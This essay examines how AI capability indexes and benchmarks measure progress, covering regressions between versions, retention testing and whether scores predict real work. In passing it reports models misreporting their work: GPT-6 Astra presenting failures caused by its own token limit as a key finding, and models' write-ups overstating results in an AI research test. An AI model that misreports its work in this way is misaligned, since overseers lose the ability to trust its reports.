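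One reason is that a record never falls. Suppose a developer releases 20 equally capable models whose test scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 20 will score about 5.6 points above the average. A chart of records would rise over the series even though no model was more capable than the first.

Records on different tests may also belong to different models. For example, the ten rising lines from the ADeLe profiles may together show a set of strengths that no single model has, because the researchers picked the leading models separately for each group of abilities.

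McShea's test of the minimum is little help here, because developers release small, cheap models alongside large ones. Comparing descendants with ancestors is more useful, which for AI means testing each release on the same tasks as the one it replaces.

### Losses between versions

A new model can be better than its predecessor in one way and worse in another. In April 2025 OpenAI published results for its reasoning model o3 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The model answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o1. But it also made up facts on 33% of the questions, up from 16%, and a chart of correct answers would not show that increase. OpenAI attributed both changes to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false.

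A lower score does not always mean a lost ability. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's test of training speed mainly because it stopped trying sooner. Broad abilities also seem to persist over longer periods. Hendrycks and colleagues measured ten of them, and GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each, though such broad scores could hide narrower losses.

Further training is one known cause of real losses. Developers often make a new version by continuing to train an existing network, which changes weights that older abilities depend on. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting. Something similar happened in Avida, where most of the programs that first evolved the hardest logic function lost a simpler one in the same step.

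How much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. In the 2025 paper *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When both methods had taught the new task equally well, the models trained by imitation had lost more of their earlier abilities. The further training moved the models' answers on the new task from those they would have given before, the more they forgot. Reinforcement learning moved the answers less because it builds on ones the model already tends to give.

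Developers also make small models by training them on the output of larger ones, a process called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published scores for its large reasoning model R1 and for smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. The two smallest had about 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1:

| Test | R1 | 7 billion | 1.5 billion |
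|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics problems) | 79.8% | 55.5% | 28.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 49.1% | 33.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 37.6% | 16.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model comes within five points of R1 on MATH-500 but trails it by 22 to 28 points on the other three tests. Someone who ran only MATH-500, the easiest test, would conclude that distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability. The small models never had R1's abilities, so these gaps show what distillation failed to transfer rather than what a model lost, though a customer who switches from R1 to the small model loses those abilities either way.

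### Tests that nobody reruns

Evaluators can detect the loss of an ability only if they keep testing for it. The four-axis index of AI models and people shows how easily that testing stops. When the index was published in September 2026, nobody had run the eight benchmarks most typical of its older question-answering axis on any frontier model of the time. The most recent results were for models from mid-2024 or earlier, and scores on most of these benchmarks were already around 90%.

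Recent models' values on that axis therefore depend on the index's assumption that each family of models improves over time. For this reason, the researchers left the axis out of their forecasts and suggested running the old benchmarks on current models. Those models can probably still answer the benchmarks' questions, which include elementary science and simple yes-or-no questions about a passage. But the index rests on the assumption that they have kept these skills and provides no evidence for it.

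The saturated benchmarks that evaluators retire are among the best tests of whether a model has kept its capabilities. Once a model scores 90%, its score can't rise much, but it can still fall far enough to show a loss.

### A retention test

A retention test would run a fixed set of anchor tasks, both old and new, on every release and report gains and losses separately. The results for 1,000 tasks might look like this:

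| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model succeeds | 640 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 110 | 220 |

The total rises from 670 to 750. An ordinary benchmark would show a gain of 80, whereas the retention test shows 110 gains and 30 losses. The new model can still do 95.5% of the tasks the old one could. If ten releases in a row each lost the same share of the old model's remaining tasks, and none regained a lost one, the last could do only about 63% of the tasks the old model could, even if the total score rose with every release.

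Some apparent losses will be due to chance. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 100 tasks 90% of the time. If an evaluator runs it twice, about nine tasks will go from success to failure and about nine the other way, even though the model hasn't changed. Making several attempts at each task would mostly solve this. For example, an evaluator could give each model ten attempts at each task and count a task as lost only if the old model succeeded at least nine times and the new one at most five. If both models succeeded 90% of the time at each of 1,000 tasks, this rule would produce only one or two false losses.

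The evaluator should also run newly added tasks on older models. Otherwise nobody will know whether those models already had the abilities being tested. Some tasks should stay secret, since a developer who knew them all could train each release to pass them while other abilities declined.

It also helps to find out why a model failed. It may have refused a task because its developer trained it to, or given up early, as Opus 4.8 did. It may also have come to rely on a tool such as a calculator, which would make it like *Vidania*, whose host may get the missing amino acids from another microbe. Running the tasks with and without tools would show whether the whole system has lost the ability or only the model has.

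## Whether the measures predict useful work outside the tests

People usually want a model for tasks that are not in any test. If the Epoch Capabilities Index measures general capability, two models with the same score should do about equally well on such tasks overall. One may be better at tax and the other at chemistry, but these differences should roughly cancel out over many kinds of work.

### Epoch AI's own work

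Epoch AI, which publishes the index, has tested models on the work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee gets, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

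*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models on Epoch's own tasks. The score is the share of requirements that the model's work met, from a list that Epoch would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

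In November Hong reported results for six recent models, again graded by hand. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. OpenAI had advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

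| Model | Round | Epoch index | Requirements met |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index between rounds but nothing on Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points and did much better on the tasks. This comparison is rough because people may apply a list of requirements slightly differently each time. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult but makes the average score understate progress.

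The index's own formula shows roughly how large a 17-percentage-point gap is. If Epoch's tasks had the gentle slope of WeirdML, moving from 65% to 82% would take about 11 index points. If they had the steep slope of ARC-AGI, it would take about four. At the recent rate of 14 index points a year, the gap between these two models, which the index rates as equal, represents between three and ten months of progress.

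Chance could explain some of the gap. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about nine points. A gap of 17 points would then fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The tasks also come from one research organisation, which has its own preferences about charts and experiments, so a law firm or a hospital might rank the models in the opposite order.

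### How the models failed

In both rounds, the models did worst on open-ended work. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the token limit had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

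In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for other tests too, because many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to automating a job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may meet the easier requirements, such as suggesting promising research directions, and miss harder ones, such as turning those directions into a workable experiment.

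A model can meet most requirements on average and still complete few tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 82%, it will do so in about 14%.

AA-Briefcase, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows the same difference on a larger set of tasks. It simulates office projects that build up week by week and end in products such as financial models and board presentations. The model has to work from thousands of scattered messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the requirements.

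### Tests built on paid work

Other organisations have built tests from freelance projects or professional tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Source | Completed freelance projects | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | Written by experts in 44 occupations |
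| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare the result with the freelancer's | An AI model checks a list of facts | People compare the result with an expert's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The best models of the same month scored from 4% to 74% on tests of professional work. An index value can help predict which model will score higher, but an employer also needs to know whether the score will be high enough.

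Human working time does not explain the differences either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to be hard for AI models and placed them among irrelevant files and half-finished projects, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task requires. The scoring also differs. GDPval counts a result as a success if judges consider it at least as good as the expert's. Judges preferred the work of the leading model, GPT-5.2 Pro, in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in 14%, for a score of 74%. A second expert of equal skill, with the same share of ties, would score 57%.

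That result is hard to reconcile with the failures at Epoch unless the tasks differ in kind. Brand and Burnham observe that all three tests give the model one fixed set of instructions and then grade one set of results. An employee can ask what a client meant, show a draft and revise it, but must also keep in mind the company's policies and other projects. Brand and Burnham therefore expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but mainly for delegating separate tasks. Even if a model scored perfectly, people would still have to plan the work, hand it out and check the results. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports polling consistent with this, in which people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

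Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test came out. The best system therefore went from completing six of the 240 projects to completing 38. Fable 5 had also set a record on the Epoch index, so the same model came first on both measures. But it completed nearly twice as many projects as the next model, a much larger lead than most buyers would expect from its index value.

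The agreement does not extend to the latest models. GDPx, released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, but on Epoch's own tasks it is well behind Fable 5.2. The two tests of real work therefore rank these models differently, although the index rates them as equal. We would expect this if the models are equally capable overall but have different strengths, or if "useful work" is too varied for any single ranking.

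Kan and colleagues criticise tests such as GDPval for selecting occupations by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields far more than others. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They also argue that Fable 5.2 is smart but too expensive for many tasks. A buyer might reasonably prefer a cheaper model with a lower index value, because capability is only one part of usefulness.

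Separate scores for different skills can predict useful work better than one overall score. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September but trailed Fable 5.1 on Lee's separate index for software engineering. Two months later, Kan and colleagues found Astra's successor weak at software engineering on a different set of tasks. Lee's index predicted this weakness and the overall index could not have, though one correct prediction is not much evidence.

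### Research inside AI companies

AI research matters especially to developers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models try to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The published technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

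GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, though both had values of about 162 on the Epoch index. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This is another pair with equal values and unequal output, but the test covers a single invention, so one lucky idea could account for the difference. The low scores are more informative than the gap between them, because both models were near the top of the index at the time and neither came close to what a few human researchers had done.

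Google DeepMind has described a similar contrast. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and AI wrote most of its production code. Yet in October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

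The 88% figure is hard to interpret because it counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person half rewrote. The amount of human work could fall a long way without changing the figure. The company's account also changed within weeks. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Newer models may explain the difference, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the October account did. Scores on an internal index can't show which explanation is right, because the same rise in scores is compatible with both statements.

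### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Predicting results outside the test is only one part of this. The tasks should also represent the whole ability, and the score should not depend on anything irrelevant.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Many of the benchmarks were meant to test something abstract, such as reasoning or safety, without a clear or agreed definition of it. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell a real difference from chance. Some benchmarks also mixed abilities, for instance by requiring the answer to a logic puzzle in a complicated format.

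Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers first define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, separate it from the tasks' other demands, and study models' errors. They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests. For example, a high score on medical exam questions does not show that a model can practise medicine.

Tests built on real work reduce one of these problems because their tasks come from actual jobs, but those tasks still have to represent work in general. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results judges can assess by looking or listening, so it consists largely of design, video and other multimedia work. GDPval covers far more occupations, but Brand and Burnham note that about 5% of its tasks involve forecasts or plans for dates that have now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of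 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

The Epoch index is harder to check because there is no agreed definition of general capability to compare it with. McShea had a similar problem: he had no list of functions to compare with a count of parts.

### The case for general scores

General scores predict a good deal about how models perform on other tasks. The Epoch index accounted for most of the variation in METR's time horizons, and ADeLe's ratings helped predict success on benchmarks that were not used to train its predictor. Results on Epoch's work tasks also fit the index when the differences between models are large. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, which trail the leaders on the index, struggled even with well-defined tasks that the leading models handled well.

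Most failures to predict useful work occur when the models being compared have similar scores. Height is a good guide to which of two children is older if they differ by half a metre, but not if they differ by a centimetre. Similarly, an index that separates this year's models from last year's can still be useless for choosing between two released in the same month.

Gaps on work tests may also come from the test setup rather than the model. Brand and Burnham describe several such problems with the Remote Labor Index. One of its test environments ran on Linux, where Photoshop and some engineering programs do not work, so models had to use weaker substitutes. Another encouraged models to use a particular video generator, which often garbled text. The first evaluations also gave each model only an hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average.

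However, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the test's makers extended the time limit and installed more software. The later rise to 15.8% came with both newer models and stronger software, so it does not show how much each contributed. An evaluator could find out by running the old models with the new software.

Effort settings and instructions also affect results. A model that stops early, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on Anthropic's speed test, might do better if told to keep revising. If so, some of the gap at Epoch would reflect how the models tended to work rather than what they could do.

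Whether that defense of the index works depends on what we want the index to predict. A model that scores 65% under poor instructions may be capable of more, but an employer would have to supply better instructions. A person who must tell the model to check that its experiment allowed enough tokens has already done part of the researcher's job. Evaluators could report two scores, one with the instructions an ordinary manager would give and one with the best instructions anyone has found.

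### Changing the conditions

Biologists can test whether an animal's ability is general or depends on a particular arrangement by changing the arrangement and seeing whether the animal still succeeds. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, Hans nearly always failed. The horse had been responding to small, unconscious movements by the questioner.

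An ability can also survive a change that seems likely to destroy it. Pezzulo and Levin describe tadpoles that developed with eyes on their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of directly to the brain, but the tadpoles could still use them to learn from light. Flatworms exposed to barium, which disrupts their cells, lose their heads and then grow new ones that work in barium. They do this by changing the activity of only a few genes, though nothing in their history had prepared them for it.

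In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. When researchers made the cells larger, fewer cells made up a tubule of the same shape, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around to form it. Pezzulo and Levin connect these cases with a definition of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, which they attribute to the psychologist William James.

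They offer these as examples of flexible problem-solving, not as a test for language models, but evaluators can use the same logic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) does so by changing school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version adds that five were smaller than average. This does not affect the total, but some models subtracted five. Such irrelevant remarks lowered the accuracy of all the models tested, in one case by about 65%. Those models are now old, so the result illustrates the method better than it describes current systems.

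Mantell and Stewart report that in a recent test, GPT-6 Astra won the video game Slay the Spire 98% of the time at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. The game is nearly ten years old, and models' training data contains a lot about it. Researchers therefore also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026, and it won 35% of games at the hardest setting.

The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so that increase does not show that Astra plays the new game better. As a rough comparison, the best human players win an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and about 95% at the sequel's. Their odds of winning rise by a factor of about 3.4, and Astra's by about 2.6. Astra may therefore have lost a little because the new game was unfamiliar, but most of its skill carried over.

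The same approach would suit tests of work. An evaluator could give a model one of Epoch's tasks in its usual form, then again with a misleading file in the folder, a missing tool or a client who changes the request halfway through. People should do both versions too, since the change may make the task harder for anyone. Suppose two models each meet 80% of the requirements in the ordinary version, and people lose five points in the altered one. If one model falls to 75% and the other to 50%, they differ in a way that the ordinary scores don't show and that matters to anyone whose work involves such complications. The evaluator would need new changes for each round, because developers could train their models on any that became known.
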